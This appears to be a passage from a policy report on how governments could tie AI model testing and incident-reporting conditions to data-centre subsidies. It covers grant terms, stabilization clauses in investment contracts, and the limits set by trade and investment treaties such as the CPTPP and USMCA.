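Approved aid can come with security conditions. In 2024 the European Commission cleared €5 billion of German aid for a chip factory in Dresden, whose owners had agreed to prioritise certain European orders during a shortage. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make growth in data-centre capacity conditional on sustainability and sovereignty requirements, according to CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*. A member state could plausibly defend a testing requirement on public security grounds,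 provided the requirement did not favour domestic companies.

### Who takes on the conditions in Brazil, India and Canada

| Scheme | Benefit | Main conditions | Who must comply | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Redata, 2025 | Relief from several federal taxes on data-centre equipment, at an estimated cost of R$5.2 billion in 2026 | Offer at least 10% of the new capacity to the domestic market, use only clean or renewable power, limit water use, and invest 2% of the equipment's value in research in Brazil | Data-centre company | Pay the suspended taxes, with interest and penalties |
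| India: tax holiday, 2026 | No Indian tax on qualifying cloud income until 2047 | Use an approved data centre that an Indian company owns and runs, and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller | Foreign cloud company | Lose the exemption |
| Canada: support for Cohere, 2024 | Up to C$240 million | Buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada | AI developer | Under the usual federal terms, payments stop and the government can demand money back |

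None of these schemes is known to require model testing or incident reports. But they show that governments attach detailed operating conditions to incentives, and that a company may accept limits on whom it serves as well as on how it builds.

For AI safety, what matters most is who receives the subsidy. Brazil's conditions would bind the company that runs the campus, which would then have to obtain any safety promise from its tenant. In India, the tax benefit goes to the foreign company that uses the data centre and cannot own the building, so a condition would bind a company at least one step closer to the model. Canada paid Cohere, which trains its own models, so the federal government could have written a testing condition into the agreement without involving a landlord. The money came from a C$2 billion programme for AI computing, so the government has other chances to include such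 a condition.

Incentives can also lapse, as Brazil's scheme did in February 2026. The president had created it by a provisional measure, which Congress did not convert into permanent law in time. The lower house passed a replacement bill that month, and a company planning to rely on the tax relief would need to check whether the bill has become law.

The CHIPS and Science Act 2022 is the best precedent for a subsidy condition that restricts what a company does abroad. A company that takes a manufacturing grant under the Act generally may not significantly expand its chip production in China for ten years. If it does, the government can recover the whole grant. Congress wrote that restriction into the statute, so the Commerce Department did not have to infer it from a general spending power.

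### A draft grant term

The British government could attach the testing and reporting conditions to the English campus's electricity discount like this:

> 1. A "User" is anyone who trains or runs a frontier model at the Site.
> 2. The Recipient shall not allow anyone to become a User until that person has signed a deed promising the Secretary of State that it will comply with clauses 3 to 5.
> 3. At least 30 days before releasing anywhere a frontier model that it trains, or plans to run, at the Site, a User shall give the AI Security Institute access to the model. After 30 days the User may release the model, whether or not the Institute has finished.
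> 4. A User shall report any serious AI incident involving such a model to the Institute within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened.
> 5. An independent auditor approved by the Secretary of State may inspect the records needed to check compliance, once a year and after any serious incident.
> 6. If a User breaks clause 3 or 4, the Secretary of State may withhold up to 12 months' support. If the breach is deliberate or repeated, the Recipient shall also repay the support it received in the previous three years.
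> 7. Clauses 2 to 6 apply while the Recipient receives support and for five years afterwards.

A schedule would define "frontier model" and "serious AI incident". The 30-day limit addresses a weakness in the planning condition, which could have let a short-staffed institute delay a release indefinitely.

Clause 2 is the flow-down, which extends the duties of the company receiving the money to the company controlling the model. A government needs one when these are different companies, as in the Stargate UK project. The data-centre company Nscale was to provide the capacity, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* described an initial plan to explore taking up to 8,000 chips from it. A grant agreement with Nscale alone would have put no duty on OpenAI.

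The government could instead rely on a promise in the lease. English law lets it enforce a term made for its benefit even though it isn't a party to the lease, but the landlord and tenant can sometimes change that term without its consent. A separate deed avoids that problem and binds the tenant even though the government pays the tenant nothing. Someone renting chips by the hour could still go unnoticed, so the subsidiary would need to check its largest customers much as it would under a cluster law.

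Clause 6 requires repayment only for serious breaches, because the clawback has to be proportionate. In a 2015 case about an £85 parking charge, the Supreme Court held that English courts will not enforce a sum payable on breach if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. The government has a strong interest in seeing a dangerous model before release, but taking back three years of support over one report filed an hour late would be open to challenge.

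The subsidiary would have to pay for its tenant's breach, so it would want the lease to require the tenant to reimburse it. Even then, the sum may be too small to deter the tenant. Three years of the North East discount comes to about £140 million, and a developer racing a competitor to release a model might decide to pay that rather than comply.

A discount paid every year gives the government more influence than an early grid connection, which is hard to take back once the campus is running. The government could ask for a deposit instead. Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms* describes a similar arrangement, in which a data-centre project would have to provide security for a commitment fee and would lose the fee if it did not go ahead. Ofgem's requirement would end when the project was ready to connect, but a deposit for AI safety would have to stay in place for as long as the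 tenant released models.

### Would a company turn the money down?

Some projects evidently don't need the incentives. Ten large data centres in the North East already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the growth zone there. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) takes this from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on. The government had said the zone could attract up to £20 billion, but officials later explained that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money companies had committed.

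OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and said it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The government had already offered the £14 discount at the affected sites, which were in the North East zone. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States, so a 5% discount barely narrows the gap.

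Energy may not fully explain why OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* pointed to copyright rules and wider uncertainties. The project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government. Ministers who want a company to keep a safety promise after its strategy changes need a binding contract.

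An earlier grid connection is probably worth far more than the discount. If the English campus rented out its 250,000 chips at $2 an hour each, its revenue would be about $4.4 billion a year. The company would not lose all of that by waiting, since it could install the chips in another country, but even a small fraction of that revenue would exceed the £47 million discount. A developer that needs computing power quickly might well accept testing and incident reporting to avoid a delay of several years.

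Ministers would speed up connections under the Planning and Infrastructure Act, and a testing requirement fits that Act's purpose poorly. Such a requirement fits more easily in a grant or loan from a fund with a broad enough purpose, but a well-financed cloud company can do without the money. The government would have more influence over a smaller operator that needs public support to finance a campus, provided the operator can find a frontier developer willing to sign the deed.

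## Can a host government promise not to change the rules?

A company that accepts conditions in return for a subsidy may also want the government to promise not to change the rules. It is about to spend billions of pounds on a building it cannot move, and the government could tighten the rules once the building is finished. Investors in pipelines, mines and power stations often manage this risk with a host-government agreement, a contract with the state that sets the terms of one large project. Many of these contracts contain a stabilization clause, which protects the investor from later changes in the law. If the cloud subsidiary obtained such a clause for the English campus, it might be exempt from a testing law that Parliament passed later, or taxpayers might have to compensate it for delays the law caused.

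### Three kinds of clause

The most detailed evidence on these clauses comes from Shemberg (2008), whose *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* is a study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, and the UN special representative on business and human rights. It sorts the clauses into three kinds:

- A *freezing clause* keeps the law as it was when the parties signed. New laws do not apply to the project.
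- An *economic equilibrium clause* makes the investor obey new laws but compensates it for the cost, for example through cash, lower taxes or a longer contract.
- A *hybrid clause* requires the state to put the investor back in its earlier position, and expressly lets the state do so by exempting it from the new law.

Each kind can be full, covering every change in the law, or limited to certain subjects or to losses above a certain size.

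### The Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline

The best-known example concerns a pipeline that carries oil from Azerbaijan through Georgia to the Turkish coast. The three countries' presidents signed a treaty supporting it in November 1999, and each government also made a host-government agreement with the pipeline consortium, as BP's *The BTC Intergovernmental and Host Government Agreements* (2002) explains. BP was the consortium's largest shareholder. Turkey's agreement lasts for 40 years from the first shipment, and the consortium can extend it twice, by ten years each time.

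If a change in Turkish law upsets the project's finances, the *Host Government Agreement* (1999) requires the authorities to "take all actions available to them to restore the Economic Equilibrium". This duty covers changes to health, safety and environmental laws, even those that bind every company in Turkey, and new court interpretations. The authorities can restore the balance by granting an exemption, which makes this a hybrid stabilisation clause. If they fail, the government must compensate the consortium and other project participants in full, with interest.

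Unusually, BP published the contracts, and human rights groups objected to them. Sheldon Leader, a legal adviser to Amnesty International, said the clause gave Turkey a financial reason not to protect rights when they conflicted with the project (Amnesty International UK). In September 2003 the consortium responded with a Human Rights Undertaking, promising not to claim compensation for anything a government reasonably had to do under treaties on human rights, labour, health, safety or the environment. The consortium also accepted that the project's safety standards would rise with domestic law, provided that law was no stricter than the highest of EU, World Bank and treaty standards.

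Campaigners thought this was too little. The Baku Ceyhan Campaign's *Statement in response to the BTC Human Rights Undertaking* (2003) pointed out that only the company had signed the undertaking and that the original clause was still in the contract. It also objected that Turkey, unlike EU members, could not adopt stricter rules than the EU's without risking a claim.

That ceiling would be a serious problem for AI safety. If the campus agreement had included the pipeline's undertaking, the subsidiary could still claim compensation over a British law requiring tests before every release, because that law would be stricter than EU law.

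### What the 2008 study found

Shemberg examined 76 contracts from the 1990s and 2000s, along with 12 model contracts that governments used as a starting point for negotiation.

| Type of clause | All contracts | Contracts from OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 12 | 0 |
| Full economic equilibrium | 27 | 2 |
| Limited economic equilibrium | 28 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 0 |

*The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. The study counted Turkey, a member, with the non-members.*

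Some of these clauses, mostly in contracts from countries outside the OECD, would exempt investors from new social and environmental laws or entitle them to compensation for complying. One metal smelter's contract froze the law for 50 years, with an option for another 50. The contracts from OECD countries mostly compensated investors only for laws that discriminated against them, and often excluded safety and security laws. The British government's model contract went further, requiring contractors to obey all new laws and absorb the cost of any already in draft when they signed.

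Law firms supplied most of the contracts, so the sample was not random, and only eight came from OECD countries. Shemberg found no reported disputes over social or environmental laws, so the study is better evidence of what the clauses allow than of how often they have stopped a government from legislating. But even without suing, an investor can use the threat of a claim to negotiate a delay or a weaker rule.

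### A claim over a 30-day delay

Suppose the government signs a full economic equilibrium clause for the English campus. Two years later, just as the campus is ready to open, a new law requires the tenant to wait 30 days while the AI Security Institute tests its model. The size of the claim depends on several assumptions:

- The campus has 250,000 chips, and the tenant rents them all at $2 an hour each, including electricity.
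- All 500 MW stands idle for 30 days, and the lease lets the tenant stop paying.
- The subsidiary saves about $100 million on electricity. This assumes an annual bill of £900 million and an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

The lost rent is 250,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $360 million. Subtracting the cost of electricity leaves a claim of $260 million, about four times what the campus would save each year from the electricity discount in the North East. If the government paid a year late and the contract set interest at 5%, it would owe another $13 million.

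Different wording would produce a very different bill:

| Terms of the clause | Claim |
|---|---|
| Full compensation | $260 million |
| The subsidiary must limit its losses, and could have rented half the chips to other customers at the same price | $130 million |
| As above, and the subsidiary bears the first $50 million | $80 million |
| Compensation only for laws that discriminate against the investor | Nothing, if the law applies to all frontier developers |

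The $260 million figure is probably too high for a real testing law, because a tenant waiting for approval of one model could use the chips for other work. But each new model could bring another delay and another claim.

If the lease makes the tenant keep paying rent during the delay, the subsidiary loses nothing. The tenant does lose money, and the subsidiary might be able to claim for that loss under a clause as broad as the pipeline's, which covers other participants' losses. A frontier developer could lose far more from a late release than it pays in rent on the chips.

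### Why governments can rarely bind their successors

The British Parliament cannot bind its successors, so a minister's contract with the subsidiary could not stop a later Parliament from passing a testing law. Similarly, the rule against fettering discretion bars ministers, councils and other public bodies from promising not to use a power that a statute gave them to use in the public interest.

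The classic case is *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883). The trustees had the power to take land for harbour works. They wanted to take some of Oswald's land and, to reduce his compensation, promise never to build on it in a way that blocked his access to the harbour. The House of Lords held that they could not make that promise, because they and their successors might one day need the land for the harbour.

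*The Amphitrite* (1921) applied similar reasoning to central government. During the First World War, British officials assured the owners of a Swedish ship that it could leave port if it brought an approved cargo. It did, but the government refused to let it leave, and the owners sued. The High Court held that the government could not use a contract to restrict its future action on matters affecting the welfare of the state, though it accepted that ordinary commercial contracts do bind the government. A promise never to regulate the AI models on a data-centre campus looks much more like the assurance to the shipowners than a contract to buy computers.

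Canada's leading case, *Pacific National Investments Ltd. v. Victoria (City) et al* (2000), arose from a waterfront development in Victoria, British Columbia. The city rezoned the land to let the developer build three-storey buildings on two water lots. In return, the developer built roads, parkland, walkways and a seawall. The council then changed the zoning to allow only one storey. The developer claimed that the city had implicitly promised to keep the zoning for a reasonable time. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the city had no statutory power to make such a promise, so the developer could not recover damages for its breach.

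The developer returned to court with a different argument and won $1.08 million, the cost of the extra works. In *Pacific National Investments Ltd. v. Victoria (City)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the city could not keep the works without paying for them, because both sides had mistakenly believed that the city could make a binding promise about zoning. The developer did not recover its lost profits. A company that improved a town's roads or power lines in return for an invalid promise about AI rules might likewise recover the cost of the improvements, but not the revenue it lost while its chips stood idle.

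### When the government promises to pay

A promise of compensation is easier to enforce because it leaves the government free to change the law. In *Wells v Newfoundland* (1999), the province had abolished the job of a utilities commissioner who was entitled to serve until he was 70. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the legislature could abolish the job but held that the province still had to pay him damages. The legislature could have taken away his right to compensation too, but only in clear words.

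The distinction between freezing clauses and compensation clauses has limits, since having to pay enough compensation can deter a government from changing the law as effectively as a ban. A city that has only the powers its province gives it may be unable to promise compensation for rezoning, whereas a national government usually has wider powers to make contracts. Lawyers told Shemberg that they had stopped using freezing clauses because many countries bar the state from promising not to legislate. IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts* describes stabilization provisions in general as "largely unconstitutional" in most developed countries. That seems too sweeping for compensation clauses, which appeared in all eight of the OECD contracts in Shemberg's sample.

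An English court would therefore probably refuse to enforce a freezing clause for the campus but would enforce a properly authorised compensation clause, unless Parliament cancelled it. Even if Parliament did, an investment treaty might let an American parent company claim compensation before an international tribunal. Turkey guarded against later legislation by giving the pipeline treaty priority over all Turkish law except the constitution. Parliament could pass an Act to protect a data-centre contract, but a later Act could remove that protection.

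### What recent AI deals contain

Stargate UK, the data-centre project that OpenAI paused in 2026, followed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). The memorandum, published in full, is "voluntary, not legally binding" and contains no stabilization clause. It says cooperation "may include" sharing more technical information with the AI Security Institute and working together on safety research. OpenAI therefore has no duty under the memorandum to submit a model for testing, and the government is free to pass a law requiring it.

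The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK promises closer work between the two countries' AI testing institutes, including on standards for measuring models. It is an arrangement between governments and puts no duty on developers.

A binding agreement that deals with safety in the United Arab Emirates was announced by Microsoft (2024) alongside its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between the two companies, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, responsible AI and customer verification. Microsoft's announcements summarise the agreement without reproducing it, and they mention no stabilization clause and no duty to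 submit models to a government institute or report AI incidents.

The conditions in the UAE come largely from the United States, which supplies the chips. Microsoft needed American export licences to send advanced chips there, and the licences came with security conditions. G42 is also testing a system that would show American officials, in real time, who is using the chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. This resembles the customer verification that a cluster law would require, but G42 adopted it voluntarily and it serves American export controls. A host state that does not make the chips has no equivalent licence to withhold.

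OpenAI has also announced Stargate projects in the UAE and Norway. The contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether either host state has promised compensation for new AI laws. Such secrecy is normal for investment contracts, but it means legislators could pass an AI testing law without knowing that the government had agreed to pay for its effects.

### Leaving AI safety out of the promise

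A government that agrees to a compensation clause can exclude AI safety law from it:

> The Investor shall comply with any law or official decision intended to reduce risks from AI models, including requirements to follow safety standards, test models or report incidents. The Government owes no compensation for the resulting cost or delay, unless the measure singles out the Investor or its customers without a safety reason.

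The final words protect the company from a government that uses safety as a pretext, but still let the government issue an order against one campus because of a security failure there. The exclusion has no ceiling tied to EU standards and does not depend on a treaty, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the pipeline undertaking. It also has a precedent outside the OECD. An infrastructure contract from the Middle East and North Africa in Shemberg's sample excluded new laws that adapted technical, environmental or security standards to scientific progress.

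An investor has little reason to demand much in return for this exclusion when it signs. Lenders care most about stable taxes, which the government can still promise. Large developers already follow safety rules in California and the EU, and British ministers have proposed an amendment that could require testing. Under the British model contract's approach, the investor would bear the cost of a law already in draft even without the exclusion.

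Removing the protection later is harder. Liberia narrowed a freezing clause in its contract with Mittal Steel to tax matters, but only after a new president ordered a review of the previous government's contracts. On the English campus, the subsidiary would give up a possible claim of $260 million for every month of delay, and could ask for a longer electricity discount or a weaker testing law in exchange.

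## Do trade and investment treaties allow such conditions?

Even if a host state signs no stabilization clause, it has made treaty commitments to other governments about how it will treat their investors, software and services. An English court will not quash a condition just because it breaches a treaty that Parliament has not enacted into domestic law. But the breach may require the state to compensate a company, or allow another government to retaliate with tariffs.

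### Which American companies can bring a claim?

Governments enforce trade treaties against each other. If a British condition broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, the frontier developer could only ask the US government to bring a complaint. Many investment treaties, by contrast, let a company itself claim damages before a panel of arbitrators, a procedure called investor-state arbitration.

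The two treaties that matter most are the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). The CPTPP has twelve members, including the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia and Singapore. The United States withdrew from the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017. The USMCA replaced NAFTA, the earlier North American trade pact, in 2020. *Canada at risk of huge lawsuits if U.K. accession to Pacific trade*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, notes that Canada agreed to remove investor-state arbitration from the renegotiated pact.

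| Host state | Can an American company claim directly? | Possible routes through a third country |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No, because the two countries have no investment treaty | Canada, Japan or Singapore |
| Canada | No, under the USMCA | UK, Japan or Singapore |
| Japan | No | UK, Canada or Singapore |
| South Korea | Yes, under the 2012 US-Korea trade agreement | Not needed |
| Singapore | Yes, under the 2004 US-Singapore trade agreement | Not needed |

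Investors use these rights to challenge technology regulation. In January 2026, American investors in Coupang, an online retailer, notified South Korea that they intended to bring a claim over its treatment of the company after a data breach.

The third column applies because the CPTPP protects companies formed under a member's law, even if Americans own them. Under Article 9.15, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the host can normally deny protection to such a company only if it has no substantial business in any member country other than the host. A host could therefore deny protection to a letterbox company in Tokyo, but the big American cloud companies have real operations in Japan, Canada and Singapore.

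Britain's accession to the CPTPP therefore opened new routes to a claim over the English campus. It gave Japanese investors general access to arbitration against Britain for the first time (Markert, Ishido and Martinez, *United Kingdom Joins the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, 2023). The agreement took effect between Britain and Canada on 1 September 2026 (CSCB, *Minister Sidhu announces Canada’s ratification of United Kingdom’s CPTPP accession protocol*), and investors from each country can now bring claims against the other's government (Blakes, *Canada Ratifies the United Kingdom’s Accession to the CPTPP*, 2026). Side letters rule out claims by investors from Australia and New Zealand.

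A company that restructures to gain a treaty's protection has to do so early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under the Hong Kong-Australia treaty. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights because the company could already foresee the dispute when it restructured. A cloud company that moved its English subsidiary under a Canadian parent today might face the same objection, because British ministers proposed an amendment in October 2026 that could require AI testing.

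The frontier developer could also claim through a foreign affiliate, since a lease can count as an investment under the CPTPP. But a customer that rents chips by the hour would struggle to show that it had invested anything in England.

To go to arbitration, an investor must give up domestic proceedings over the same measure, apart from requests for interim orders, and must bring the claim within three and a half years of learning of the breach and the loss. Tribunals award money and do not strike out conditions, so a company that mainly wants to avoid testing would usually do better with judicial review.

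Some treaties exempt certain screening decisions from claims. The CPTPP excludes Canada's decisions on whether to permit an investment under the Investment Canada Act. Canada would argue that this covers conditional permission. Markert and colleagues describe Britain's exclusion as covering decisions to block acquisitions, so an order that allowed the developer's lease subject to AI conditions might fall outside it.

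### Equal treatment

Article 9.4 of the CPTPP requires *national treatment*, meaning that a host must treat foreign investors no less favourably than its own "in like circumstances". A testing condition that applies to every developer above a computing threshold should satisfy this. Ontario's preference for Canadian data-centre owners is much more open to challenge, because it favours investors by nationality and the article also binds regional governments.

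A threshold can still discriminate in practice, for example if officials set it just above the largest British model so that only American developers have to comply. Under a footnote to Article 9.4, tribunals consider whether a distinction serves a legitimate public welfare objective, so the government would need evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous. A round number that other laws already use, such as New York's 10^26 operations, looks less suspicious than one chosen to spare a local company.

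In Canada, Article 19.4 of the USMCA also requires equal treatment of like "digital products", including computer programs, whoever developed them. If Ontario tested OpenAI's models but exempted comparable ones from Cohere, a Canadian developer, the United States would have good grounds for complaint. Neither this rule nor the CPTPP's national treatment duty covers subsidies, so a government can fund its own AI companies without offering foreign ones the same.

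### Performance requirements

Article 9.10 bans a closed list of demands on investors. A host government may not, for example, require a company to export a set share of its output, buy local goods or transfer technology to someone in the host's territory. The article expressly does not apply to any other requirements, and the list does not include safety frameworks, model evaluations or incident reports.

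The testing condition could still fall under two items on the treaty's list of banned requirements. The first stops a host from making an investor hand over technology, production methods or "other proprietary knowledge" to anyone in the host's territory. If the AI Security Institute demanded a permanent copy of a model, the developer could argue that the state had forced such a transfer. Letting evaluators send questions to a model on the developer's own computers transfers much less. The second bans requirements that prevent the use of a particular technology, which could include a ban on running an untested model. This second rule does not apply to measures that protect legitimate public welfare objectives, provided they are not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade.

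The ban covers promises as well as orders, so a government cannot avoid it by asking for an undertaking during investment screening or by making a landlord write one into a lease. Unusually, it also protects investments from non-member countries. Britain would have to comply even for a campus owned directly by an American parent, although only another CPTPP government, not the parent, could enforce the ban.

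The list of prohibited conditions is shorter when a company accepts a condition in return for an advantage such as a subsidy. The shorter list omits technology transfer, so a government can ask for deeper access to models in a grant agreement than in a permit. It still includes preferences for local goods, which is another reason for Britain to be careful with the Data Centre Covenant's preference for UK suppliers.

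### Does testing give the state access to source code?

CPTPP Article 14.17 bars a government from demanding access to source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of importing, selling or using software. According to the text published by Knowledge Ecology International, the article covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure. An unreleased frontier model is hard to describe as mass-market. The article also protects only software owned by a person from another member country, so the American tenant of the English campus could not rely on it.

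The question matters more in Canada because Article 19.16 of the USMCA has no mass-market limit and also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code" (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). Japan accepted a similar rule in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States.

Whether a test breaches this rule depends on what the evaluators receive. In the simplest tests, they type in prompts and study the answers, and see no more code than a customer does. They might also ask for a version of the model without its safety filters, or for records of its reasoning, and the developer can supply both without showing any code. But if they ask to read the program that trained the model, they are plainly asking for source code.

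Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fall between these cases. The developer would argue that the article exists to protect the part of a product that competitors most want to copy, which for an AI company is the weights. The developer could add that the USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A neural network carries out such a sequence, and the weights determine the result.

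The host state has the better argument, which is that the article does not protect model weights. Training produces the weights, and nobody writes them or can read them as instructions. They are stored in a file separate from the code, and the same program can run many models by loading different weights. The article protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it, and the weights are not in the source code. Treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, which favours the state, although a tribunal would also consider the article's purpose.

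No ruling has settled the matter. ICPA, a trade association, notes in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) that the agreement does not expressly address model weights, and says it had found no completed panel report on the digital chapter. According to Policy Options (2026), the CCIA, an American technology lobby, has asked for an AI annex that would stop governments from demanding disclosure of weights. The request suggests the industry does not think the present text clearly protects weights, though lobbies often ask for rules that confirm protections they believe they already have.

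Even if model weights did count as source code, Article 19.16 lets a regulator obtain source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against disclosure. The text does not require harm and a complaint to come first, although Policy Options reads it that way, and regulators often inspect things before anything has gone wrong. Because the examination must be "specific", a request for the code of one named model would qualify more easily than a standing demand for the code of every new model.

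### Computer locations and licensing procedures

USMCA Article 19.12 bars a government from making a company use or locate computers in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Policy Options warns that a province that tied electricity to rules on data governance might face a challenge under it. The three AI conditions carry less risk, because they apply to a campus that the company has already chosen to build in the country and do not stop it from using computers elsewhere. Extra terms could raise that risk, so a province should avoid, for example, requiring a developer to serve Canadian customers from Canadian machines or to keep a copy of each tested model on site.

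The CPTPP has a similar rule with a wider exception. A government may depart from the rule to achieve a legitimate public policy objective if the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily and restricts no more than the objective requires (Geist 2016). Both agreements have a comparable exception to their separate rule on moving data across borders. That exception could matter if a safety standard stopped a developer from sending model weights abroad.

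The WTO's services agreement governs services trade between Britain and the United States. Its Article VI requires a country to administer general measures reasonably, and to decide on applications within a reasonable time, in sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers. CPTPP Article 10.8 contains similar duties, and under it governments should also try to base licensing on objective, transparent criteria. A testing condition with no deadline is vulnerable to challenge under these rules. The 30-day limit in the draft grant term would remove most of that risk.

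### Fair treatment and indirect expropriation

Investors often claim a breach of *fair and equitable treatment*, which some older treaties require without defining. A company might argue that a new testing law violated the legitimate expectations it relied on when it built its data centre. That argument is difficult under Article 9.6 of the CPTPP, which requires only the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law. Disappointing an investor's expectations is not a breach by itself, so the company would have to prove something worse, such as a serious denial of justice.

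An older treaty could be more generous to investors. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Accedes to the CPTPP* explains that Britain's bilateral investment treaties with CPTPP members remain in force, and that investors may be able to choose between those treaties and the CPTPP. Britain's treaty with Singapore dates from 1975, so a company that owned the campus through Singapore might avoid some of the CPTPP's modern limits.

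Indirect expropriation is a measure that leaves the investor with formal ownership but has an effect equivalent to taking the property. Under the CPTPP, a tribunal considers the measure's economic impact, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Non-discriminatory rules that protect public health, safety or the environment count as expropriation only "in rare circumstances". A 30-day wait for one model would fall far short of expropriation, since the campus could run other work. Revoking a finished campus's permit over one late incident report might qualify as expropriation.

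A government does not expropriate anything merely by withdrawing a subsidy under the subsidy's own terms. A clear clawback clause therefore protects the state under the treaty as well as in an English court.

| Obligation | Safety-standard condition | Testing condition | Reporting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Low risk if the threshold ignores nationality | Same | Same |
| Performance requirements | Low, unless the standard favours local products | Higher if evaluators keep a copy of the model | Low |
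| Source code | Low | Low for prompts, uncertain for weights, high for routine access to code | Low |
| Location of computers | Low, unless weights must stay in the country | Low, unless tests must use local machines | Low |
| Licensing procedures | Higher if the standard is vague | Higher without a deadline | Low |
| Fair treatment and expropriation | Low | Low for a short wait, higher for an indefinite ban | Low |

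### What the exceptions cover

Article 9.16 of the CPTPP protects environmental, health and other regulation only if it is "otherwise consistent" with the investment chapter, so it offers little defence to a state that has breached the chapter.

The rules on services and digital trade give the state a stronger defence, borrowed from Article XIV of the WTO services agreement, for measures necessary to protect human life or health. This clause fits some AI risks well, although Policy Options objects that nobody designed it for AI. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen directly protects human life, but testing for biased hiring advice would need another justification. The state would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and the developer would probably propose its own tests or those of the American government's institute as an alternative.

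The security exceptions are wider. Both the USMCA and the CPTPP let a government apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and these exceptions also apply to the investment chapters. The words "it considers" suggest that the government decides for itself what is necessary, and the United States has long argued that no tribunal can review such a decision.

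A WTO panel rejected that argument in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It invoked the security exception in the WTO's goods agreement and said the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel disagreed and examined the defence in stages:

1. The exception on which Russia relied covers action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 amounted to one.
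2. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith.
3. The measures had to be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests. They were, so Russia won.

Britain would have trouble using the WTO security exception to defend routine testing, because a general worry about frontier AI is not an emergency in international relations. The security clauses in the USMCA and the CPTPP do not mention an emergency, so they give the host government more discretion. A tribunal would probably still require good faith and a plausible link between the measure and the host's security. Testing whether a model can attack power stations would have that link, but demanding the developer's commercial plans would not. If the United States brought a case against Canada, it would also have to explain why Canada could not judge its own security when the United States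 claims that right for itself.

### Huawei's claim against Sweden

The closest investment case concerns Sweden's ban on 5G equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred mobile networks from using the equipment in 2020, citing concerns from the security service, and a Swedish appeals court upheld the ban (TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*). Huawei began arbitration in 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. Tech Observer cites a Swedish broadcaster's report that the company initially sought 5.2 billion kronor, about $550 million.

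Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on its objections before hearing the main case. The tribunal refused in June 2023 because the objections were too closely connected with the substance of the dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). No award appears to be public. The refusal did not decide who should win, but it shows that a security justification does not necessarily end a claim early, even after the domestic courts have accepted it. Huawei complains that Sweden singled it out and excluded it from a market. A developer that must pass the same test as its competitors, and is then allowed to release its model, has a weaker complaint on both points.

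### Pressure outside the treaties

American tariffs are a greater risk to a host state than a tribunal ruling. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. Canada had already announced in June that it would drop its digital services tax to help trade talks, and it completed the repeal in March 2026. ICPA points out that no panel had ruled against the tax.

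Despite the concession, the United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend the USMCA, which started a cycle of annual reviews (Van Dyk (2026), in *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement remains in force until 2036 (Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*), but the United States now charges 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. If trade stayed at that level, the duty would be $10 billion, nearly forty times the $260 million claim for a month's delay at the English campus. Talks broke down in August, and news reports linked the collapse partly to rules on how streaming services promote Canadian content, though American officials dispute this. In November Prime Minister Mark Carney described renewed discussions as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival (2026), in *Canada, Mexico Press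 Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

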